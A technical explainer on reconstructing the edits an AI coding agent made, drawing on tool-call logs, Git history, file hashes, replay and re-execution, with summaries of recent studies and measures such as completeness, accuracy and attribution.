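# Reconstructing what an AI coding agent changed in a codebase

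## What an agent's edits are and which records they leave

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code by calling tools in a loop. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent returns a set of changed files minutes or hours later. It may have rewritten one function four times, or tried a fix and dropped it, and most of that history is missing from the finished code. Reconstructing what an agent changed means using whatever records the run left to work out which edits it made, in what order, and what the files contained in between.

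As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out any changes to files. The harness gives the model a list of functions, called tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which names the tool and gives its arguments. The harness extracts the call from the model's output and executes it. If the tool writes to disk, the files change at that moment. The harness then adds the result, such as the text of a file or an error message, to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user without another tool call.

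Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives an example from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The model calls the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command and appends the output under the same identifier as the call, so that anyone reading the log can match them. A single user request can trigger hundreds of such calls. The trajectory is the ordered record of the calls and their results in one run.

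An agent can edit a file in two ways. In a structured edit, the model calls a dedicated editing tool whose arguments specify the file and the text to write, often as a passage of old text and its replacement. In a shell write, the model requests a command, script or other program that changes the file. For example, `sed -i` substitutes text in place, and a formatter can re-indent a whole directory. A shell command can also contain the new text itself. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), GPT models send a complete patch, in a fixed format, inside a shell command, so the log contains the new text just as it would for an editing tool.

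A tool call is also only a request. Some harnesses refuse an edit if the old passage occurs twice in the file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, reports that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, tries progressively looser matches and, if they fail, has a model repair the request. The edit made to the file can therefore differ from the one requested, so a log of requests without their results is an unreliable record of what changed.

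Most projects keep their files under Git, a version-control program. The working tree is the project's files as they currently exist on disk. A commit is a stored snapshot of those files with a message, an author and a time. A diff lists the lines added and removed between two snapshots, and people usually call the diff that an agent submits at the end its patch. Git makes a commit only when a person or program asks for one, so if an agent writes a version of a file and overwrites it before the next commit, no commit contains that version. Git can also combine or rewrite existing commits, and Willison, in *Using Git with coding agents*, advises treating a project's history as "a deliberately authored story" and not as a permanent record of what happened.

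### Three targets of reconstruction

The easiest thing to recover is the net change, which takes only two snapshots. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, write S₀ for the base state (the files before the agent's first action), Sₜ for the working tree after the first t actions, and S_T for the tree after the last one. The submitted patch is then

Δ = diff(S₀, S_T).

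This expression leaves out everything between S₀ and S_T. An agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60 and later sets it back to 30 has made no net change.

A harder target is the sequence of file states, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on up to S_T. This sequence can include important edits that the final diff doesn't show. In one run that Gupta and colleagues rebuilt, Gemini 3 Flash worked on a task from Django, a Python web framework. Its first edit exactly matched a fix that 22 successful runs had also reached. Its second edit replaced that fix with a seven-line condition, three more edits trimmed the condition, and the run failed. Someone with only the final diff would see a wrong fix and have no reason to suspect that the right one had been in the file for about a third of the run.

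The hardest thing to reconstruct is the sequence of edits, including which action turned one state into the next and who or what performed it. Attribution, which means assigning a line or change to its author, may stop at "the agent" or identify a session, a prompt or a single step. It becomes difficult as soon as more than one party writes to the same files. If a developer fixes a typo while the agent is working, or the editor reformats a file on saving, a series of snapshots includes those changes but doesn't show who or what made them.

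These targets are ordered by how much information they contain. Given the base state and a complete list of edits, one can replay the edits (apply them in order) to get every intermediate state, and the first and last states then give the net change. This does not work in reverse, because many different sequences of edits lead to the same final files, and a snapshot taken after two edits does not show where one stopped and the other began.

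### Records that may survive a run

Which target is within reach depends on what somebody, or some program, stored while the agent was working. Five kinds of record turn up:

- A Git commit stores the project's files as they stood when somebody asked for the commit, with an author, a time and a message.
- An editor event stream stores each change to an open file as it happens; the CodeWatcher plugin in *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), for instance, logs insertions, deletions, copies and pastes, with the time and the text.
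- A tool-call log stores each request the model made, its arguments, and the result that came back.
- File observations around actions store a hash or a full copy of the files just before and just after each thing the agent does.
- Attribution notes store the link from lines or commits to the session, prompt or step behind them, for example as Git notes, short texts attached to commits, which *Tracybot* (2026) combines with commits and snapshots.

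A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If a file's hashes from two different times don't match, the file changed in between, but identifying the change requires copies of the file from both times or some other record.

No single entry on this list is enough for the hardest target. Goel and colleagues had to compute the intermediate file states because their trajectories contain every tool call but none of those states. Git stores file states but not the tool calls that produced them. He, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECAP* that one ordinary commit may bundle hours of work and dozens of prompts, and that chat logs and Git histories share no identifier for matching them. Some vendors have begun to add one. GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) that each commit by its cloud agent now links to the full session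 log.

Records also expire. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session's last snapshot. After that, commits may be the only remaining record of what the agent did.

### What a console log contains: Agent ATO

Raw tool-call logs are long and hard to read, so Agent ATO (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) turns a log into a picture. It uses a small extension to Pi, an open-source coding agent, that writes the events of a run to a file in order. The file contains the model's messages, tool calls, shell commands and their results, along with timestamps, token counts (tokens are the units of text that models process), and markers for the start and end of each turn. In Pi, a turn is one model response together with the tool calls it triggers. Agent ATO draws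 each turn as a small rectangle and lines the rectangles up from left to right in the order of execution, regardless of how long each turn took.

A script assigns coloured tags to turns by matching command and tool names against fixed rules. Discovery covers searches such as `find`; Reading covers commands such as `cat` or `git diff`; Writing covers the edit and write tools and `rm`, which deletes files; and Execution covers tests, builds and scripts. A turn can have several tags. Clicking a rectangle opens the log entry underneath.

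Kawamoto and colleagues ran the coding agent Pi ten times on each of two real bug reports, with the same prompt every time. They compared two runs that attempted a similar fix for a bug in the photo application Immich. The agent repeatedly ran tests after its edits in one run, but made several edits without ever testing them in the other. Two runs on a bug in the analytics tool Metabase used many tokens for different reasons. In one, the model went back and forth between possible fixes for long stretches, while in the other, the agent read large files.

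The log is useful for reconstruction because it shows whether each edit came before or after each test, which a final diff cannot show. Agent ATO does not rebuild the files, though, and its tags are rough. Nobody has yet checked their accuracy, and because the rules go by command names, a script that overwrites a source file can easily be tagged Execution but not Writing. The evidence so far comes from a handful of selected runs by one agent.

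### Who needs the reconstruction

Reviewers often have to judge large changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the median model in Goel and colleagues' study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had for the same task, although most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the trajectory, the record of how the change came about, helps reviewers, using review agents in place of people. With the diff and the repository alone, the reviews recovered 23.03% of a set of 882 reference comments. Adding the full trajectory raised this to 25.87%, but the figure rose in only four of six set-ups. Four other ways of presenting or using the trajectory gained between 4.05 and 7.32 percentage points over the diff alone. A language model wrote the reference comments,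 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

One case shows how a review agent can gain from reading more than the patch. The coding agent had remarked mid-run that its new code would still call the conversion functions that developers register themselves. This remark, which was not in the patch, prompted the review agent to test the claim, and it found that the new code bypassed such a function.

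Some developers want to return to the code as it was before something went wrong. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at each prompt and lets the user rewind the files to it. Others want to know which code they wrote themselves. One participant interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) asked for a tool that would mark the generated sections and show the prompts that produced them.

Researchers use reconstructed states to measure how agents work, rather than how often they succeed. Gupta and colleagues analysed about 154,000 trajectories and measured how often an edit moved the code further from a known solution. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, such edits made up from 0.9% (GPT-5.2-codex) to 16.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the edits that changed this distance. The share was only weakly related to how many tasks a model solved.

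Evaluators need to check what an agent did against what it reported. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which the user changes the code during the task, the grader has to decide whether a harmful edit by the user is still active at the end. The grading instructions require evidence from the trajectory and the final repository, and forbid inferring a code change from the agent's statement alone. Thupakula (2026), in *Before the First Edit?*, examined systems that are supposed to give an agent a plan before its first edit to the source code. The final patch can't confirm that they did, because it doesn't show the order of events.

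### Bursts and shell writes

Two habits of coding agents interfere with nearly every method, and the first is speed. An agent can make several edits within seconds (an edit burst), while many recorders store nothing until edits have paused for a set time, called the debounce window. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder of the same name for the VS Code editor that works this way. If the agent adds a function, renames it, and corrects the two places that call it within one window, FlightRecorder stores a single snapshot of the finished result. It also keeps the time and affected files for each event, so a researcher can still count the edits, but the version with the old name is lost.

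The other habit is editing through the shell. Thupakula describes a run of Pi on a Django task in which three calls to the editing tool for `django/contrib/admin/utils.py` returned the same format error. The agent then sent two `sed -i` commands that named this file. Neither reported an error, and the file appears in the final diff. One of those commands probably changed it, but Thupakula does not claim so because nobody had recorded the file's contents before and after each command.

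How much this matters depends on the record. Claude Code's checkpoints track only changes made with its own editing tools, which Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit, so rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands. In Dick and colleagues' trial of FlightRecorder, one group's agent worked through the command line for about half an hour, which left a gap in the data. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering*, has this problem for the whole run because it has no editing tool and makes all its changes with shell commands such as `sed` and `awk`. A tool-call log separates the edits in a burst but may show a shell write only as a command whose effect one has to guess. Full copies of the working tree include shell writes, whatever program made them, but don't separate the edits in a burst unless somebody takes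 a copy before and after every action.

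## What would show that a reconstruction is right

A full reconstruction specifies every state of the files from the base state S₀ to the final state S_T, and the action that led from each state to the next. The first and last states are usually easy to confirm, but the states in between are harder because many different runs could share the same start and end.

### Why the final diff does not determine the path

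Suppose the diff contains five changes to separate lines, none of which depends on another. The agent could have made them in 5! = 120 orders, all ending in identical files but passing through different intermediate versions of the code. Since each change can be present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, including the initial version S₀ and the final version S_T. The run passed through only four of the other 30, and the diff doesn't show which four. If a test failed halfway through the run, the diff therefore doesn't show which version it failed on.

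Dependencies between changes reduce the number of edit sequences that could have produced the same final code, since an agent can't edit a line before it exists. But the number is still unlimited, because an agent can add a line and delete it again any number of times.

Such detours can determine whether a run succeeds. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a case in which the agent found the repair and the tests passed with two modified files in place, one of them an automatically generated parser table. A late checkout (a Git command that restores a file to a stored version) then removed the new table. The agent submitted its patch without testing again, and the patch failed.

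Perhaps one could guess the order of the edits from the code itself. *EditFlow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for human developers. One of its examples is a commit to the program kitty that adds a parameter and passes it down a chain of function calls. The commit has eight separate blocks of changed lines, which allow 8! = 40,320 orders, but only a small fraction would feel natural to a developer. The team tuned a prompt for a language model to judge whether one edit leads naturally to another, the reverse, either, or neither. On hand-annotated commits, the model's answers were right 87.26% of the time.

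That score is for natural order, which can differ from the order in which the edits were made. If one edit defines a function and another calls it, the correct answer is "either", which doesn't show which edit was made first. Agents don't reliably follow the natural order. When Liu and colleagues made the first edit of the kitty commit and let Claude Code suggest the next, it skipped the two steps they considered natural and proposed a later one. They also point out that a log of edits records only one of many reasonable orders. That is a drawback for their purpose, but the logged order is the one a reconstruction of a run should recover.

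### Completeness, accuracy, order and attribution

To score a reconstruction, somebody has to know what really happened, for instance because they scripted the session themselves. Let R be the list of real changes, C the list of changes in the reconstruction, and M the changes in C that happened as stated. Then

completeness = |M| / |R| and accuracy = |M| / |C|.

A reconstruction's completeness, or recall, is the share of the agent's edits that it lists. Its accuracy, or precision, is the share of its listed edits that the agent actually made. A reconstruction can score high on one measure and low on the other. If the agent made twenty edits and the reconstruction lists only one well-documented edit, it is 100% accurate but 5% complete. Adding plausible guesses may make it fairly complete but quite inaccurate.

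Order accuracy is the share of pairs of correctly recovered changes that the reconstruction puts in the right order. This measure is lenient. Five changes form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring changes still gives 90%, even though one of the four intermediate states is wrong. Attribution accuracy is the share of correctly recovered changes that the reconstruction assigns to the right agent, session, step or person.

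These figures all depend on what counts as one change. If a formatter rewrites twenty files, a reconstruction that overlooks it has missed either one change or twenty. In the example below, a change is whatever one action did to one file.

### An example session with six changes

In an invented session, an agent works with two files. `parse.py` contains a function that turns text into a whole number with the line `return int(s)`, and `report.py` contains unrelated code. Both files match the last commit when the agent starts. Each letter in the table stands for a version of a file, and A and P are the base versions.

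| Step | Action | `parse.py` afterwards | `report.py` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit tool adds a debug line, `print(s)` | B | P |
| 2 | Edit tool changes `return int(s)` to `return int(s.strip())` | C | P |
| 3 | A `sed` command deletes the debug line | D | P |
| 4 | A formatter rewrites `report.py` | D | Q |
| 5 | `git checkout` restores `parse.py` | A | Q |
| 6 | Edit tool changes `return int(s)` so that empty input gives `None` | E | Q |

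If the agent now commits its work, the commit shows the changes from steps 4 and 6. That is two of six, so completeness is 33%. Both changes are real, so accuracy is 100%, but the commit doesn't show which came first or that a formatter produced one of them. It also doesn't contain the debug line, the attempt with `strip()` or the decision to abandon that attempt.

The list of structured edits contains steps 1, 2 and 6, in the right order, so completeness is 50%. Replaying only these three fails because step 6 has to match `return int(s)`, but after steps 1 and 2 the replayed file is version C, which contains `return int(s.strip())` instead. The failure proves that something is missing from the list.

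A replay program with looser matching could hide the gap. It might accept the `strip()` line as close enough and replace it, and the reconstruction would then wrongly show the agent changing the `strip()` version into the `None` version. Accuracy would drop to two out of three. The debug line would also stay in the file, so the replay would end in a different state from the commit.

Hashes taken before and after every action detect all six changes. The hash of `parse.py` goes from A to B, C, D, back to A and then to E, and the hash of `report.py` goes from P to Q at step 4. Because hash A returns at step 5, a reader can tell that this step restored the original file without reading the command. A hash can also confirm a guess about a file's text. If deleting the debug line from version C produces the hash recorded for D, the guess about the `sed` command's effect is almost certainly right.

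### Checks, from weakest to strongest

For most archived runs, nobody has the true list of changes, so nobody can calculate a reconstruction's completeness or accuracy. The only available checks are tests that a correct reconstruction should pass.

The weakest test is the final-state check, which compares the replayed files with the files the agent submitted. A complete reconstruction has to pass, but an incomplete one can pass too. In the example, a history with only steps 4 and 6, in either order, produces exactly the right files despite missing four changes. Goel and colleagues report that 96.7% of their SWE-bench Verified trajectories passed, but we can infer little from this about how many intermediate states were right. Their method also makes the check easier to pass for some files. If a shell command wrote a file, they recover its state after the command by starting from the final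 version and undoing the later structured edits. A file rebuilt this way is more or less guaranteed to match the final version. For `parse.py`, the method would correctly recover version A after step 5 but leave B, C and D unknown.

Gupta and colleagues' replay has the same limit. It doesn't run arbitrary shell or Python commands, so it can't apply the changes those commands make. In one situation they describe, the actions involved almost always came in pairs, so the replay still ended in the right state. Between the two actions, the state was wrong, which caused a false dip in their measure of how far the code was from a known solution.

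The old text quoted in an edit call gives some evidence about the file's contents in the middle of a run. A strict harness makes a replacement only if the file contains the quoted text, so a successful call shows that the text was there just before the edit. Step 6 quoted `return int(s)` and succeeded, so the `strip()` version must have been gone by then. No structured edit removed it, which means the missing change must lie between steps 2 and 6. This evidence covers only the quoted lines. Step 2, for example, would have succeeded with or without the debug line from step 1. A call that overwrites a whole file quotes no old text and provides no evidence of this kind. Success is also weaker evidence in a harness such as Gemini CLI, which accepts approximate matches.

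Hashes from before and after each action are much stronger evidence, because they let you check the reconstruction against the real run at every step. They also reveal writes that happened between the recorded steps.

*minspect*, an open-source tool by the developer ivenlau, records coding agents' edits and traces each line to the prompt behind it. It links edits into a chain by checking that the file's hash before edit N+1 equals its hash after edit N. If the hashes differ, the tool starts a new chain so that it doesn't credit the agent with lines the user wrote. Before undoing an agent's changes, it also checks whether the file on disk has changed since the last recorded edit, and if so, it stops unless the user overrides it. It doesn't undo any changes from sessions imported from Codex, because those logs contain only the changed regions of files.

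The three structured edits in the example form the chain A to B, B to C, then A to E. The chain correctly breaks between C and A, but that one break covers two changes (steps 3 and 5). The agent was responsible for both, but a developer's own edit would cause an identical break. The formatter's changes to `report.py` cause no break because no structured edit touched that file. If a later command had put the debug line back after step 3 and the agent had never run the checkout, `parse.py` would have returned to version C, and the chain would have looked intact with two changes missing.

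Hashing files before and after every action, including shell commands, closes most of these gaps. Thupakula hashed Python files this way in experiments and lists what the method still misses: writes that the same action reverses, symbolic links, other file types, and unlogged programs running alongside the agent.

The most demanding check is independent re-execution. A separate program reruns all the recorded actions, including shell commands, on a fresh copy of the base state and compares each result with the original. If the log had left out step 5, the rerun would stop at step 6. If it had left out the formatter, `report.py` would end with the wrong hash. Re-execution is strongest when hashes from the original run exist. Without them, the program can compare only the tool outputs and the final files, so it could miss two changes that are absent from the log and cancel each other out.

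Thupakula re-executed 408 short runs by small local models and got identical output in 403. In the other five, only the wording of some output differed, such as retry messages from a package installer without network access, and the hashes of the Python files matched at every step. This is a good result, but the runs were easy to reproduce because only 51 of them changed a Python file, the first such change always came through the editing tool, and the shell allowed no network access or installations.

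### What the checks missed on archived runs

Older runs are harder to repeat, even when the only thing to replay is a finished patch. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) worked with the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code and records how each version performs. The archive contains 6,006 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Before grading each patch, the system had removed any changes to test files and to one test configuration file, so replaying the stored patches could have tested code that differed from what the system had graded. Ding and colleagues rebuilt this filter, and its output matched the graded patches in size and checksum in all 6,006 cases.

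Checking outcomes would not have caught the problem. Running the grading program over the archived test logs reproduced 5,999 of the 6,006 verdicts, or 99.88%. But this procedure never applies a patch, so it would have produced the same figure with the wrong patches.

The replay also started from a different base state. Its software images had the evaluation harness's set-up edits already committed, while the original runs had left them uncommitted. When those edits are uncommitted, a diff against the last commit can mix them with the agent's. In 1,203 of the 6,006 evaluations, about a fifth, the graded patch contained lines that match version requirements inserted by the harness's installation commands. Ding and colleagues identified these lines by their text, which doesn't prove who wrote them in each case. Still, crediting the agent with every line of such a patch would probably misattribute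 some of them.

Rerunning the right patch on the right commit can still give a different result. The team repeated 1,929 of the evaluations six times each, and 23 consistently disagreed with the archived verdict. Seven of the 23 disagreements disappeared on a second machine. All seven involved one Django task, which passed in all 42 reruns on the first machine and failed in all 42 on the second. Commits, patch hashes and exit codes matched, and the cause remains unknown. The same thing could happen to a test or code generator that an agent ran halfway through a session, so a mismatch on a rerun doesn't by itself prove that the log is wrong.

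A related problem is that a snapshot's hash covers only what somebody chose to store. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark environment whose tools can fail at random. They saved snapshots of runs at 24 intermediate states, restored each snapshot five times, and let a fixed script continue without a language model. In all 24 states, the five copies had identical hashes and behaved identically to one another. But they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

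The snapshot left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All five copies shared this omission, so comparing them with each other could not reveal it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found it only by comparing the copies with a separate run of the original. The final grade didn't reveal it either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the grade was always the same.

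They therefore want anyone who draws conclusions from a restored state to publish a measured rate of agreement with a reference run. The experiment is small and artificial, and the differences were in what happened after the restore, not in the contents of source files. But when someone re-executes an agent's commands, what happens after the restore determines the next file state. Saving and restoring the random-number position removed every divergence. So did rebuilding the state by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning with the same starting seed, because the replay used up the same random numbers as the original run.

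## Comparing version-control snapshots

Most runs leave no hashes from before and after each action, but the project was probably under Git. Each commit stores complete files, so anyone can compare any two commits, even a year apart, without knowing what happened in between.

### How Git computes a diff

Git treats a file as a list of lines. To compare an old version of n lines with a new version of m lines, it looks for the longest series of lines that appears in both in the same order, with or without other lines in between. Old lines outside this common series count as deleted, and new lines outside it count as added. If the series has L lines, the diff contains

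(n − L) + (m − L) = n + m − 2L

lines, and no shorter list of deletions and additions turns the old file into the new one. (Git's default algorithm takes shortcuts when a comparison gets expensive, so its diffs are sometimes slightly longer.) A block of neighbouring changed lines is called a hunk.

Suppose a file has three lines, `open`, `read` and `close`, and an agent overwrites the whole file with `open`, `check`, `read`, `close`. Then n = 3, m = 4 and L = 3, so the diff is a single added line, although the agent wrote four lines and discarded three. The diff would be the same if the agent had inserted only `check`, or if it had tried ten other versions first.

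Two snapshots can have more than one shortest diff. If two neighbouring lines A and B swap places, Git can show this as A moving down or B moving up, and either way the diff has one deleted and one added line. The choice depends on the algorithm, and Git offers several, so two people can get different diffs from the same two commits. Git also guesses which files were renamed, based on how similar they are, because it doesn't record renames.

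### What squashing, amending and rebasing remove

The commits between the first and the last could fill in some of the missing steps, but the original commits are often not preserved. Changes usually enter a shared project through a pull request, a series of commits that its author asks the maintainers to merge. In a squash merge, GitHub combines the series into one commit on the main branch, so twenty commits made over three weeks appear there as a single change with one date and one author.

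In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) counted the commits per merged pull request in eight well-known projects that squash at least some of them. The average ranged from 2.6 in React to 7.3 in Hugging Face's Transformers, and between 35% and 65% of the pull requests had more than one commit, so squashing them would discard history. Among public projects with over 1,000 commits, the share that used squash merges rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because they recognised squash merges by GitHub's standard commit title, which projects can change. But they counted any project with at least one squashed commit, so the 39% doesn't measure how much history was lost.

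GitHub often keeps a pull request's original commits even after they are squashed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison of pull requests written with and without agents, fetches the latest commit of each pull request separately, even if it came from a fork. The original commits are a better starting point for a reconstruction than the main branch.

Amending a commit, like squashing a series of commits, removes intermediate versions from the history. The command `git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit with a new one that includes the latest changes. If an agent commits, sees a test fail, repairs the code and amends, only the repaired version remains in the history. The replaced commit stays in the local repository for some weeks and can be found through Git's reflog, a local list of the commits each branch has pointed to. Git doesn't include the replaced commit when somebody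 pushes or clones the project.

Rebasing can also change the order of commits. Git reapplies them one by one, usually on top of a newer version of the project, and the user can reorder, drop or combine them along the way. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009), Bird, Rigby and colleagues warned researchers that a project's official history may therefore not reflect what happened. Reordered commits keep their author, date and changes but get new hashes, which is also a problem for attribution records that refer to commits by hash. Bird and colleagues suggest searching developers' own repositories, where the unedited series may still exist. If it doesn't, few tools can help, according to *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025).

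A rebased history can contain states that never existed during the run. If the user moves the third commit ahead of the second, the new history includes a version the agent never worked on or tested, with the third change but not the second. This can also happen without a rebase, because `git add -p` lets a developer commit only some of the hunks in the working tree. A commit is therefore good evidence of an intermediate state only if it captured the whole working tree during the run and has not been rewritten since.

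Even the net change takes some care after a merge, because one has to find the right pair of commits. GitHub records the commit that a merge produced. *Testing with Coding Agents* finds the one before the merge as follows:

- After an ordinary merge or a squash merge, it is the first parent of the recorded commit.
- After a rebase merge of N commits, it is the commit N steps back. The rewritten commits are matched to the originals by author, author date and message.
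- After a fast-forward merge, in which the main branch simply moves ahead to the pull request's last commit, it is the first earlier commit that doesn't belong to the pull request.

The difference between the two commits also includes anything that people changed while resolving conflicts, so it may contain lines the agent never wrote.

### Recorded edits compared with commits, 2012

*Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?* (Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, 2012) measured how much human work never reaches a commit. CodingTracker, a plug-in for the Eclipse editor, recorded every edit that 24 Java programmers made over a combined 1,652 hours of work. Thirteen of the programmers were students or interns at the University of Illinois, and eleven worked on open-source projects.

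Raw edits are a poor unit for counting because one edit can be a single typed character or a whole pasted class. The team therefore converted the edits into operations on the syntax tree, which represents each name, number and statement in the code as a node. Adding, deleting or updating a node counts as one change.

A change is shadowed if a later change hides it before the next commit of the file. When a programmer changes the same node twice before committing, the second change shadows the first. For example, if a programmer sets a factor to 4.9, refines it to 4.89 and then commits, the version history doesn't include the 4.9. When a programmer adds a node and deletes it again before committing, all changes to that node are shadowed.

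Overall, 37% of changes were shadowed and never reached version control. Of these, 78% were neither undone edits nor edits that only commented code out or back in, so most of the lost changes were real work. The figure comes from the 15 participants whose commits the plug-in could observe, and participants who recorded for longer count for more.

The share also reflects older version-control systems, because the plug-in logged commits to CVS and Subversion. Every Subversion commit goes straight to a server that the whole team shares, and Bird and colleagues note that developers largely kept false starts and experiments out of it. Git users can commit privately as often as they like, which may have lowered the share since, though squashing those commits would raise it again.

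*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent for agents. It covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from public projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the users' commits. Agents overwrote some of the rest, but most of it was code that users decided not to commit. Excluding code that agents overwrote, the survival rate was 65.4%.

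About 41% of the agents' code was thus missing from the commits. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 37% from 2012. Negara and colleagues counted operations, so three renames of one variable were three changes, while Baumann and colleagues counted code that an agent had written. The 41% figure is also unsettled. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, quote a survival rate of 44% from an earlier release of the same dataset. The developers in the dataset also chose to publish their sessions, so other users may keep more or less of what their agents write.

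### Regrouping a squashed patch

If only the squashed patch is left, a language model might still be able to divide it into sensible steps. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this by giving an agent the base version of a project and one squashed diff, cut into hunks. The agent must sort the hunks into an ordered series of commits, and it chooses how many to make. Each hunk must go into exactly one commit, and the commits must apply in order without conflicts. The agent writes no new code and cannot see the project's Git history.

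The data are 800 series of real commits from ten Python projects, including pytest and Flask. Each series has two to eight consecutive commits by one person, with at most 48 hours between neighbouring commits. The median series has 12 hunks in 6 files. In 35.4% of the series, at least one file contains hunks from different commits, and 59.5% of the commits touch two or more files, so file boundaries don't reliably show which hunks belong to the same commit.

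Lin and colleagues first check whether the proposed commits can be replayed. Their measure, PPAR, is the share of initial stretches of the series (the first commit, the first two, and so on) that apply without conflict. This check was easy to pass, as every method except random grouping scored at least 0.988, including the trivial method of putting everything into a single commit.

To compare a grouping with the developer's own, they use the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. For each pair of hunks, it checks whether the two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. If RI is the share of pairs on which they agree, then

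ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI),

where the expected RI is the agreement that chance alone would produce. An ARI of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no better than chance.

The last measure, TCR, doesn't require the developer's grouping. Lin and colleagues took the finished code, removed one proposed commit at a time and reran the tests that the series had modified. TCR is the share of failing tests that fail for only one of these removals. A high value suggests that each commit contains a self-contained piece of work. Only 151 series had tests suitable for this.

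| Set-up | ARI | TCR | Outputs with every hunk assigned exactly once (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.459 | 0.917 | 798 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 | 0.871 | 712 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 | 0.827 | 652 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 | 0.780 | 550 |

Making one commit per file gives an ARI of 0.340, which is higher than two of the four set-ups. The developers' own commits have a TCR of 0.922, only slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. On the hardest series, GPT-5.4 still reached an ARI of 0.414, while Kimi K2.5 fell to 0.120. Each set-up had one attempt per series, and GPT-5.4 ran in a different harness from the others, so the ranking doesn't reflect only differences between the models.

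The team repeatedly found two kinds of error in the agents' logs. Agents put unrelated hunks into one commit because the hunks were in the same file, and they grouped tests or helper code with the nearest edit instead of the change it belonged to. For example, one squashed diff mixed a timeout fix, a refactoring of the option parser and a version bump. The developer's timeout commit included hunks from a source file, a type file and a test file, but left out the refactoring next to the fix. Hints about which hunks depend on each other raised MiniMax's ARI by 0.075 and Kimi's by 0.049, but made no significant difference to the two stronger set-ups.

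Some earlier studies of separating mixed changes used test cases made by combining unrelated commits. When Lin and colleagues tested a simple text-clustering method on cases like these, it scored 0.333 higher than on real series of commits, although it was given the correct number of commits in both. Real consecutive commits share files, names and helper functions, which makes the boundaries between them harder to see.

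Even with a perfect score, a tidy history of this kind is not the actual history. ARI ignores the order of the commits, and PPAR tests only whether an order works, not whether anyone followed it. The hunks come from the net diff, so code that somebody wrote and later removed, such as the debug line in the six-change session, can't appear in any group. A reconstruction has to recover an agent's wrong turns, but Lin and colleagues deliberately avoided the history of agent sessions because wrong turns and corrections would have interfered with a test of how well an agent organises finished work.

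Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they divided a change the way the developer did. The groupings by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other with an ARI of 0.591, better than either matched the developers'.

### Labelling the changes between close snapshots

Liang and colleagues used snapshots taken much closer together than commits. Their dataset, DECODE, comes from a VS Code extension that offers AI completions and saves the current file whenever the developer pauses for a second. It follows 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers through 53,614 before-and-after pairs. The pairs mostly show developers changing completions by models from 2024 and early 2025, so they differ from a coding agent's edits to its own work.

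The team first had to find the completion in each later copy of the file. They compared successive snapshots with `git diff --histogram`, one of Git's alternative diff algorithms, and mapped the changed lines back to the original completion. They then repeated the task by hand for 125 pairs, each consisting of the first and last snapshots in a series, where errors had the most time to build up. The program had found 94.7% of the edits, and the code it extracted overlapped by 88.1% with the code extracted by hand. But the team discarded snapshots that differed too much from the original, so completions that developers rewrote heavily may be under-represented.

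GPT-5-mini then labelled how each changed line differed from earlier versions. Its prompt contained the original completion and the previous, current and next versions, and offered five labels:

- *Modifying functionality* means that the line changes what the program does.
- *Customizing* means new names or values with the same logic.
- *Improving code quality* covers syntax, formatting and comments.
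- *Starting over* means that the developer deleted the line or commented it out.
- *Unchanged* means identical to the previous version, down to the last character.

If a line was ambiguous, the label higher on this list took priority. The team had derived the categories by annotating 85 snapshots themselves. On a sample of 120 pairs, the model's labels matched those of human raters 94% of the time. That is high, but Liang and colleagues don't report which labels the model confused. Also, 56% of all snapshots fell under modifying functionality, so always choosing that label would be right more than half the time. The task is also easier than reconstruction because the model is given both versions and only has to describe the difference.

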